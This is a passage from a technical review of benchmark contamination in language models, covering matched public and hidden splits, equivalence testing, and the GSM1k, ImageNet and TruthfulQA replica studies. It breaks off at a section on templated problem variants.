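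The formula also implies that two splits can give a reference model the same average score but give a stronger model different ones. Suppose every problem in one set has difficulty 0, while in another set half the problems have difficulty −2 and half +2, all with a = 1. A reference model of ability 0 scores 50 percent on both sets, but a model of ability 1 scores 73 percent on the first and 61 percent on the second. If the first set were public and the second hidden, the stronger model would show a 12-point gap without having seen any of the problems. The two splits therefore need similar distributions of difficulty and similar discriminations, as well as matching average scores.

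Examination boards face a related problem when they set a new paper each year. The scale of item response theory has no natural zero: adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Its unit is arbitrary as well, since doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination changes nothing either. A difficulty of 0.5 from last year's analysis therefore need not mean the same as 0.5 from this year's. To connect the two, boards include some of the same questions, called anchors, in both papers. If the anchors' difficulties have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ in the first analysis, and m₂ and s₂ in the second, the conversion from the second scale to the first is

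b₁ = A·b₂ + B, with A = s₁/s₂ and B = m₁ − A·m₂.

For example, suppose the anchors' difficulties have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1 on last year's scale, and mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.8 on this year's. Then A = 1.25 and B = 0.575, so a new question with difficulty 1 on this year's scale has difficulty 1.25 × 1 + 0.575 = 1.825 on last year's. The board can compare all the questions, although no candidate took both papers.

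This works only if an anchor is equally hard for equally able people in both groups. Testing specialists call a violation differential item functioning. Xiao and Cheng point out that a contaminated question is an example, since models that have memorised it answer it correctly more often than their ability would predict. Published problems therefore make poor anchors. If they link two groups of models and only one group has memorised them, the estimate of that group's ability will be too high, and new problems given only to that group will appear harder than they are.

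Analysts can look for anchors that behave consistently. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, selects the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. It uses these anchors to put each language on the English scale, then tests each remaining question for a shift in difficulty. The same procedure could identify individual memorised problems, but it would fail if a model had memorised most of the public set, because the most consistent questions could then be memorised ones.

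The public and hidden splits of a benchmark don't need shared questions, because the same models can answer both and their scores can be used to match the splits' difficulty. This works only if none of the models has seen the public problems. Otherwise the procedure is circular. Suppose the reference models would solve 70 percent of the public problems unaided, but memorisation has raised their score to 80 percent. A benchmark maker who relies on this score will choose hidden problems that the models solve 80 percent of the time. Models that have memorised as much will then show no gap, and a clean model will score 10 points lower on the public split than on the hidden one.

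Finding enough clean models is difficult. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng found no clean reference model for nine of the benchmarks, because almost every model was newer than the benchmark. They then tried a collection of 69 models. The few clean ones were old and weak, and the estimated advantage of the possibly contaminated models on GSM8K changed sign depending on how they weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark published midway through the models' release dates, so that clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

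Adding more models of the same kinds does not solve this. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a large multiple-choice benchmark, uses 1,000 models, but only 869 are distinct, and they come from 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the paper, this duplication is harmless for estimating difficulty. It is more serious for a contamination check, because variants of one base model have largely the same training data and so may have memorised the same problems.

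*GIM* avoided the circularity by estimating the difficulty of all 820 problems before publishing 615 of them, so none of the models used for the estimates could have trained on the problems. Later models can be scored with these fixed difficulties, and the public and private splits need not be equally hard because the estimate of ability takes difficulty into account. Any later recalibration should leave out models released after publication, because their memorised answers would make the public problems look easier than they are.

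### Testing for equivalence

After measuring both sets, a benchmark's makers usually test for a difference and call the sets comparable if it is not significant. This test can miss a difference of several points, as with the replica of TruthfulQA.

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The makers first fix a margin, the largest difference in difficulty they will tolerate, and then try to reject the hypothesis that the sets differ by at least that much in either direction. In the standard version, with a 5 percent error rate, they may declare the sets equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90 rather than 95 percent because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5 percent.) For the invented reference model that scored 71 percent on 500 public problems and 69 percent on 500 replica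 problems, this interval runs from −2.8 to 6.8 points, so the sets fail the test at a margin of 3 points and even at 5.

The margin should depend on the claim the benchmark has to support. If its makers want to treat a 5-point gap as a sign of memorisation, a possible 4-point difference in difficulty is too much. Small margins are expensive, however. For a reference model that scores 70 percent on two sets that really are equally hard, an 80 percent chance of passing at a margin of 3 points requires

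n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 4,000

problems in each set. Using many reference models reduces this, because a problem's average solve rate varies less than a single right or wrong mark. If the averages over 20 clean models have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 1,700 problems are enough.

Plots cannot replace such a test. *GIM* describes the difficulty distributions of its public and private problems as "visually indistinguishable". But its difficulties vary so much that the averages of two random splits of these sizes could easily differ by 0.65 units by chance, assuming a roughly normal distribution. For comparison, all the models on its leaderboard fall within a range of about 3 units. Such a difference does little harm in GIM, which corrects for the difficulty of each problem. It could matter in a benchmark that compares raw percentages, and it would not be visible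 in a histogram.

When an equivalence test isn't feasible, the makers can at least state how large a difference they could have missed. Xiao and Cheng do this for their comparison of original and reworded questions, reporting smallest detectable effects of 3.4 to 5 points across four benchmarks.

### How proof technique can mimic contamination

Consider two problems that any textbook would put in the same chapter.

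- Problem A: How many ordered pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy 1/x + 1/y = 1/12?
- Problem B: How many ordered triples of positive whole numbers satisfy 1/x + 1/y + 1/z = 1?

A standard trick solves Problem A. Clearing the fractions gives xy − 12x − 12y = 0, and adding 144 to both sides gives (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144. Both x and y must exceed 12, so each way of writing 144 as an ordered product of two positive integers gives one solution. Since 144 has 15 divisors, the answer is 15.

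The equation in Problem B does not factor this way. Instead, the solver can assume that x is the smallest of the three numbers. Then 1/x is at least 1/3, so x is at most 3. It cannot be 1, because nothing would be left for the other two fractions. If x = 2, the other two numbers are 3 and 6, or 4 and 4, and if x = 3, they are both 3. These three solutions can be arranged in 6, 3 and 1 orders respectively, so the answer is 10.

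Suppose a public set and a hidden set each contain 1,000 problems, all of these two kinds. Factoring solves 60 percent of the problems in the public set and 40 percent in the hidden set. Clean reference models solve 60 percent of each kind, so they score 60 percent on both sets, and the sets match by every measure described so far. A newer model, trained on other factoring problems, solves 95 percent of the first kind but still only 60 percent of the second. It scores 81 percent on the public set and 74 percent on the hidden one. The gap of 7 ± 3.6 points is statistically significant, even though the model was not trained on any problem in either set.

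In general, an imbalance in one technique produces a gap of

(q₁ − q₂) × (r₁ − r₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of public and hidden problems that yield to the technique, and r₁ and r₂ are the model's accuracies on problems that do and do not yield to it. Here this is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. Subtracting the reference models' gap does not help, because that gap is zero. What would help is to compare the two sets one technique at a time. The newer model scores 95 percent on factoring problems in both sets and 60 percent on the rest in both. If it had memorised public problems, it would do better on these than on hidden problems of the same kind.

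Imbalances like this are likely in replica sets, because writers who want to avoid copying a problem may also avoid its central idea. They also make real contamination harder to interpret. A model that trains on the public problems may learn the factoring trick from their solutions without memorising any answers. It will then improve on both sets, but more on the public one, where the trick is more common, so part of the gap between the sets will not come from memorisation.

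### Tagging problems by technique

To compare sets one technique at a time, someone has to label each problem with the technique it requires. Models can't yet do this dependably, at least from the problem alone. *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that language models struggle to identify the core techniques a proof needs on their own, so it adds these techniques to 121,000 theorems whose proofs are already known. A proof can have several core techniques. Labelers should work from solutions without knowing which split a problem belongs to, since that could influence borderline decisions.

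For formal proofs, software can use structure as a substitute for technique. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) records whether Lean proofs that split a goal into two parts are balanced, meaning the parts take similar amounts of work, or whether one part takes much more. Of its 100 test problems from the same source as the training data, 51 have balanced proofs, compared with only 43 of its 135 problems from another source. A model that is especially good at balanced proofs would therefore have an advantage on the first set even if the two sets were otherwise identical.

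Tags could also come from the groups that Goudarzi and colleagues derived from models' internal activity. Two language-model judges found a specific shared approach in 82 and 77 percent of these groups, but in only 6 and 11 percent of comparison sets whose members came from different groups. Asking for a different method on the same problem usually moved the solution to another group, while rewording the problem usually left it in the same group for seven of the eight models. No human checked the judges' decisions, and the groups differ between models, so the groups seem better suited to finding imbalances than to defining official categories.

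Fine-grained tags also require many problems. Dividing the 28 strata of *ProofGap* by twenty techniques would create 560 combinations, which would take 5,600 problems to fill with ten each. In practice, benchmark makers have to settle for balancing the totals for each property separately. This leaves some combinations uneven. For instance, the public geometry problems might rely more on coordinates than the hidden ones.

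Many problems also have several valid solutions. In Problem A, a solver who does not think of factoring can observe that the smaller number must lie between 13 and 24 and try all twelve values. This is close to the method for Problem B, so for that solver the two problems call for the same technique. A tag taken from the published solution records only the method its author used. Tagging the methods that several clean models actually use would be more informative, though a new model may still find another.

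### Solutions the author did not intend

A problem's author may not know all the ways to solve it. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, reported two cases in 2026, both from Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. According to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, several GPT-5 models solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics. Pantone accepted the solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. In the other case, described in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before. It appears to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know of the preprint.

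In both cases, any label based on the author's solution would have been wrong, because the problem tested something else and was easier than its author believed, at least for a model that could find the shortcut. The preprint also shows that keeping a problem hidden does not hide the published mathematics that solves it, so a model that knows or can look up that mathematics will do well without having seen the problem. If such shortcuts are equally common in both splits, they raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged, but they distort the gap if one split has more of them, for example because outsiders have reported shortcuts in the public problems and the makers have repaired only those.

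A benchmark that marks only the final answer cannot detect this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the general point that such benchmarks do not verify whether a model reached the right answer for the right reasons. Large or intricate answers make guessing harder, but they do not rule out a numerical search. Requiring a formal proof excludes unproved guesses, but a model may still prove the result by an unintended method. Jana and colleagues wanted their system's Lean proofs to follow the strategy of the original text, but found no reliable automatic check. Existing checks use language models as judges, which they considered too slow and too inconsistent for training.

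### Splits made by method

Some researchers deliberately make proof methods differ between the two sets instead of balancing them. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope et al., 2023) does this with 98,734 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. Such libraries often have several similar theorems next to one another. Two neighbouring results about quaternions, for example, have identical proofs, so a random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test. *LeanDojo* therefore includes a second split, in which every test proof uses at least one premise (an existing definition or theorem) that no training proof uses.

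All the provers did much worse on it. Yang, Swope and colleagues conclude that random splits had overstated earlier systems' ability, because the systems could prove theorems by memorising the proofs of similar ones. But one of the provers, tidy, follows fixed rules and learns nothing from data, and its success rate also fell, from 23.8 to 5.3 percent. The unseen-premise theorems must therefore be harder in themselves, at least for tidy. The last column of the table shows how each of the other provers would have done if its score had fallen as much as tidy's on the probit scale.

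| Prover | Random split (percent proved) | Unseen premises (percent proved) | Expected from tidy's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | 23.8 | 5.3 | – |
| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| ReProver without premise search | 47.6 | 23.2 | 16.8 |
| ReProver | 51.2 | 26.3 | 19.1 |

GPT-4 scored almost exactly as expected, and both versions of ReProver, the system that Yang, Swope and colleagues trained, scored higher than expected. This suggests that the greater difficulty of the theorems could explain the whole drop. However, Tidy is only a rough measure of difficulty. It may be unusually bad at proofs that depend on one particular theorem, in which case the expected scores are too low and memorisation may still have contributed to the drop.

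More recent work takes greater care to keep related theorems on the same side of the split. *DAPS* (2026), a paper on premise selection, has one test set of 1,000 queries drawn at random from Lean's library and another of 1,000 from source files excluded from training. Excluding whole files keeps neighbouring theorems together. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* puts all altered versions of a theorem on the same side, while balancing source and proof length. It also gives every theorem the same name, so a model cannot recognise one by its name. These precautions keep near-copies from appearing on both sides, but the same proof technique still can.

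In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the solution technique. They wrote 40 problem generators across six domains, designed each generator around one solution strategy, and used them to build training and test sets that differ in a known way. In one arrangement, the test problems need the same method as the training problems but are larger, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. In another, the test problems need two methods together that the model was trained on only separately.

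A third arrangement keeps the type of problem and changes the method. In training, a model might count the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, taking each possible number of c's in turn. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Working through cases is now impractical, but the only words to exclude are those that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

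Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Changing only the size of the test problems was enough to make the gains differ. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points on problems of the size used in training and by 53 on larger ones, while in geometry the gains were 31 and 8. When the test required a new method, accuracy usually stayed near zero, regardless of how much the model had improved on the familiar kind of problem. In most of these cases the test problems were also very hard for the model before training, so the effects of difficulty and technique are not fully separated.

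The exception is a task on the rank of a matrix. Before training, the model already solved 70 percent of the problems that needed the new method. Training lowered that score by 30 points and raised accuracy on problems that needed the practised method by 56, so the difference between the two scores shifted by 86 points. The test problems were generated separately from the training problems, but if those needing the practised method had been a benchmark's public split and the others its hidden split, this shift would have looked like strong evidence of memorisation.

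## Replica test sets written from scratch

Most public benchmarks have no reserved split, so anyone who wants to check them for contamination has to build a replica test set. The best-documented replicas copy GSM8K, part of TruthfulQA, and two image benchmarks. Their makers worked unusually hard to match the originals and published enough detail for outsiders to judge how close the match is.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

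In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image classification benchmarks CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. For about a decade, researchers had tested new classifiers on the same images and kept whichever scored best. The classifiers had not trained on these images, but years of selection might still have inflated their scores.

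The team repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. They took the new CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the originals came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period. Two graduate students on the team labelled the CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet, the team paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as the original makers had done. The team kept the finished sets small, at 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, in case the original makers had already used most of the easy images.

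Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Original images (percent) | New images (percent) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
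| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well from the old ones:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95 percent intervals for the two slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means that a lead on the old images grows on the new ones. For example, two CIFAR-10 classifiers that scored 90 and 95 percent on the old images should score about 79 and 88 percent on the new ones. Increasing tuning on the old images should have made such leads shrink, so Recht and colleagues did not attribute the lower scores to overfitting. However, inflation that raised every old score equally would not change the slope.

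They blamed harder images instead, and for ImageNet they had direct evidence. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed a given class, and the share who said it did is the image's selection frequency. From a single pool of candidates, the team built three test sets with different selection frequencies and checked the labels by hand. On the set with an average frequency of 93 percent, classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the original images. At 85 percent they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73 percent 11.8 points lower. The choice among correctly labelled pictures moved scores by 14 points, about the spread among all the convolutional networks developed since AlexNet. Retuning the classifiers, or training them on part of the new set, did not explain the drop. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people were about as accurate on the original images as on the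 new ones that the classifiers found hardest.

The main ImageNet replica was the set with a frequency of 73 percent, chosen because the original images averaged 71 percent. By this measure the replica should have been slightly easier than the original, but classifiers lost almost 12 points of accuracy on it.

### The bias from matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the discrepancy to the matching of selection frequencies. With about ten votes per image, a measured frequency can easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points. These errors average out over all images, but not over images chosen for their measured frequency.

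A small invented example shows why. Suppose there are two kinds of image. A worker selects a clear image with probability 0.9 and an ambiguous one with probability 0.6. Clear images make up 80 percent of the benchmark but only 40 percent of the pool of new candidates, because the benchmark's makers have already filtered out many ambiguous ones. Ten workers vote on each image, and the makers of the replica pair benchmark images that got eight votes with candidates that got eight votes. The probability of exactly eight votes is

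45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.194 for a clear image and
45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.121 for an ambiguous one.

The share of clear images among those with eight votes is therefore

0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) ≈ 0.865 in the benchmark and
0.4 × 0.194 / (0.4 × 0.194 + 0.6 × 0.121) ≈ 0.52 among the candidates.

Both groups of images got 80 percent of the votes. If new workers voted, the benchmark images would average about 86 percent but the candidates only 75, because many of the candidates were ambiguous images that got a high share of the first vote by chance. If the makers match candidates to benchmark images at every vote count, the whole replica has the same measured average as the benchmark, 84 percent, but a true average of about 80.

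This is regression to the mean, the same effect that makes problems look easier than they are when benchmark makers choose them by reference-model scores. More votes reduce it but never remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, if each image gets n votes, a share n/(n + c) of the replica's images follows the benchmark's distribution and the rest follow the candidate pool's. The constant c depends on the shape of the two distributions. In their illustration c is 4, so the share is 71 percent with ten votes per image and 91 percent with 40.

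The original votes cannot reveal the bias, because the makers chose the images to agree with those votes. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected 40 new votes per image, with stricter screening of workers. The original images now averaged 85.2 percent and the replica's 80.7, so the replica was 4.5 points behind, not 2 points ahead as it had seemed. After correcting for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. The bias thus explains roughly 8 points, or 70 percent, of the drop.

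Recht and colleagues were therefore right that their images were harder, but they had matched them to the original images less closely than they believed. The remaining 3.6 points could come from years of tuning on the original images or some other difference between the sets. The correction applies only to ImageNet, since the CIFAR-10 replica did not use selection frequencies. Matching two sets on any noisy measurement, such as the solve rates of mathematics problems, risks the same bias, and detecting it requires a second, independent measurement.

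### GSM1k

Language models may actually have trained on the test problems, which a replica can help detect. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the image study in building GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K. They work at Scale AI, which paid its annotators about $180,000 for the project.

Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that number of steps. The instructions ruled out paraphrases and any help from language models. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model has to find his selling price per share (24/6 + 40 = $44). Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419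 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make problems harder for models, so the team dropped another 170 to match the sizes of the answers, leaving 1,205.

The step counts are rough because software estimated them by counting calculator marks in GSM8K's solutions, and not all solutions use these marks consistently. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the finished sets in three other ways.

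In the first comparison, 19 annotators looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to find the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83 percent of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the result is compatible with guessing. Even at the upper end, the annotators would have recognised only about one new problem in twenty and guessed the rest. This is good evidence that the two sets look alike, though problems that look alike can still differ in difficulty.

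To compare difficulty, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the replica may be slightly easier. But individual results varied by about one problem either way. If the two averages are independent, people could on average solve anywhere from half a problem fewer to one problem more per session on GSM1k.

The last comparison used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models from before GSM8K, which scored about the same on both sets. GPT-2 solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in either set, too few to reveal a difference. Pythia-12B, also trained on text from before GSM8K, scored 4.9 percent on GSM8K and 3.0 percent on GSM1k with one of the study's two prompts. An equal shift on the probit scale would lower a model's score from 50 percent to 41. That calculation is unreliable for scores so close to zero, and the gap may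 be due to chance, but near-equal scores from such weak models do not rule out a real difference in difficulty.

Braun points out that a classifier trained on the problems' text could check whether the matching is complete. Haimes and colleagues had already tried this on the 50 problems that Scale AI published in 2024. Their classifier distinguished these from GSM8K's problems slightly but significantly better than chance. This may overstate the difference, because an early version of the GSM1k paper mistakenly printed some problems from an unfinished draft of the set.

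### Which models did worse on GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, giving each one five worked examples from GSM8K's training set before every problem. They repeated the test with another prompt whose examples came from elsewhere. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K (percent) | GSM1k (percent) | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
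| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral family did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k in almost every version and size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got half the test right, about as much as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

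With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models did significantly better on GSM8K in a two-tailed test at the 5 percent level. If the two sets were equally hard and no model had an advantage on GSM8K, chance would produce one or two such results. (The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-tailed, and so half the two-tailed values.) After a Bonferroni correction for 63 tests, only Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 8B Instruct remain significant. With the other prompt, 12 models did significantly better on GSM8K, but only five of them were among the original 17, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one model.

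If memorisation causes these gaps, models with large gaps should also find the text of GSM8K unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this by adding up the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a test problem and dividing by the number of characters, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link much stronger, but the other statistics in the paper fit the weaker version better.)

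Several models break the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigned GSM8K's text the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned the highest, but their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, which scored its reasoning during training, passed on the correct steps without the problems themselves. Llemma assigned the text a high probability, and its developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet it had almost no gap. Contamination is therefore probably only part of the explanation for the gaps. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

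*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, is similarly cautious, concluding that the study gives reason to worry about exposure in these particular models but does not rule out every explanation other than contamination. That seems right for the study as a whole, though the evidence of contamination is considerably stronger for a few models, such as Math-Shepherd, than for the rest.

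### Why the strongest models had small gaps

The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong models may have learned to solve such problems in general, so it hardly matters whether they have seen GSM8K, or their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully. The researchers favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its two scores, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

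This argument is weaker than it looks. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a much smaller model, had a gap of only 0.9 points with the first prompt. The scoring software also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. When people extracted the answers by hand, Mistral Large's gap rose to 1.7 points, not far below the software's 2.6 for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct. With margins of error of about 2.5 points, the models' gaps may not differ at all.

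Memorisation also could not have raised the leading models' scores by much. A model that solves 92 percent of GSM8K unaided would gain only 2 points from memorising a quarter of it, and the margin of error on GPT-4o's gap is also 2 points. The results therefore rule out large inflation of GPT-4o's score, but they give little evidence of how much of GSM8K it had memorised.

### The release of GSM1k and later scores

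Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k once three open models with different origins had reached 95 percent on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Until then, it published only 50 problems. The team had to send the rest to developers' servers to test commercial models, so it also held back a few extra problems in case of a leak.

As promised, Scale AI published GSM1k's questions and answers, apparently around March 2025, as the public dataset *gsm1k* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The team had also promised an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the data, but the dataset lists no licence. That may be why Braun still described GSM1k in August 2026 as impossible to redistribute.

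By then GSM1k was of little use for comparing the best models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet first with 96.6 percent on GSM1k, followed by GPT-4o with 95.7 and the open model Llama 3.1 405B with 95.6. People extracted these answers by hand, which changed some models' scores greatly. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rose from 82.5 to 95.2 percent. Today's leading models are far stronger and would presumably make very few mistakes.

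Smaller models still show gaps. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models, a family of open chat models, score 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. One scores 86.1 percent on GSM8K and 82.6 percent on GSM1k. The paper gives contamination with GSM8K as the suspected cause, and describes GSM1k as having no chance of appearing in existing training data. That was true in 2024, but GSM1k had been public for most of a year when the paper came out. A model trained on both sets may show no gap, so GSM1k is now a safe test only for models whose training data predate its release.

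### A replica of part of TruthfulQA

GSM8K tests arithmetic, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors. One TruthfulQA question is when the brain stops being able to rewire itself. The correct answer is never, and the wrong options include the age of 25. Retro-Misconceptions, the replica by Haimes and colleagues, covers only the questions in TruthfulQA's misconceptions category that were not filtered with a version of GPT-3.

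To write a new question, the team drew an old one at random and imitated its topic and sentence structure without copying it. They also imitated TruthfulQA's quirks. For example, it mentions the United States far more than any other country, and when "I have no comment" is among the options, that option is almost always correct. The team advises copying the original's rate of mistakes too. They wrote the questions without language models but used software to find where the sets still differed. In one early version, the new questions were less similar to one another than the old ones were, so the team compared word frequencies.

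They accepted the replica only after it passed four tests.

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference for three older models (points) | −1.3 ± 2.8, −1.2 ± 7.4, −3.3 ± 8.0 | 0 |
| Classifier's accuracy at telling the sets apart (percent) | 53.7 ± 3.3 | 50 |
| People's success at finding the odd one out of three (percent) | 31.3 ± 7.1 | 33.3 |
| p-value for similarity of meaning (percent) | 6.7 ± 1.9 | above 5 |

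The classifier was BERT, a small language model. The team trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, changing which fifth was held out until BERT had judged every question. For the odd-one-out test, 23 people studied ten labelled questions from each set and then judged ten groups of three questions. In the test of meaning, software turned each question into a list of numbers that reflects its content and calculated the average similarity between questions within each set. It then shuffled the questions between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produced a result as extreme.

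The difficulty test was not very sensitive because its margins were wide and all three older models were weak. To improve these models' performance, Haimes and colleagues gave them sample questions, let them choose several answers and added a prompt that encourages truthful replies. The test of meaning was a narrow pass, since the margin on its p-value extends below the 5 percent threshold.

The makers also expected a replica to need several rounds of revision before it passed. A set revised until it passes may pass partly by luck, just as the matched ImageNet images got their votes partly by luck. Repeating the odd-one-out test with new participants would be a cheap way to partly check for this.

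Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models released after TruthfulQA. The largest gap was 16 points, and gaps appeared in commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as in open models such as Mistral, Gemma and Phi-2. The gaps for three models can be compared with a more direct sign of contamination from an earlier study. Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to supply the missing text. A model that reproduces the option word for word has very probably seen the question.

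| Model | Gap on the replica (points) | Hidden options reproduced exactly (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 | 15 |

All three models had evidently seen some of TruthfulQA, so memorisation is a plausible cause of the gaps. But the model that reproduced the most text had the smallest gap. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, as Haimes and colleagues acknowledge, and being able to recite a wrong option does not necessarily help a model choose the right one.

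They conclude that any significant gap must come from the public benchmark's influence on the models. That would follow if the two sets were equivalent, but all four tests could have missed one difference. TruthfulQA was written first and could use the most famous misconceptions, so the replica may have had to use less famous ones. A newer model trained on many articles debunking the famous ones would then do better on TruthfulQA even if it had never trained on the test questions. Older models would not reveal this difference if they had learned few of the corrections in either set.

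### How the replicas compare

All these replicas followed the original procedures and matched the original test sets on whatever their makers could measure. None was tested for equivalence to the original within a margin fixed in advance, and in each case a difference in difficulty of several points could have gone unnoticed, as it did on ImageNet.

The pattern across models is more informative than the average drop. On the image benchmarks, a classifier's old score almost determined its new one, as expected if the new images were harder for every classifier. On GSM1k, models with similar public scores dropped by different amounts. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B both scored about 82 percent on GSM8K, but Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points on the replica and Llama 3 70B only 1.1. The difference of 6.1 points has a margin of error of at most about 4.4, if the models' errors are independent or positively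 correlated. A replica that was harder for every model could not easily cause this difference. The difference could still come from training on similar problems rather than from memorisation, and Math-Shepherd stands out partly because it has one of the largest gaps among 63 models.

The replicas of GSM8K and TruthfulQA give different results for the strongest models. GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but 11.1 points lower on Retro-Misconceptions than on the original questions. Both results could be right. A strong model can work out an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it has to have read somewhere that a popular belief is false, so exposure to the test questions may help even a very capable model. The new misconceptions may also just be harder. Deciding between these explanations would require a model about as capable as GPT-4 that has never seen TruthfulQA,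 perhaps one trained today on text from before 2021.

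## Templated variants and what GSM-Symbolic showed

Writers of a replica set have to show that their new problems match the old ones, and templates avoid much of that work. A template is a problem whose names and numbers are replaced by variables, plus the conditions that keep it solvable. A program fills in the variables to produce as many variants as needed. If a model solves the published problem but often fails on its variants, it may have memorised the published answer.

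### From a problem to a template

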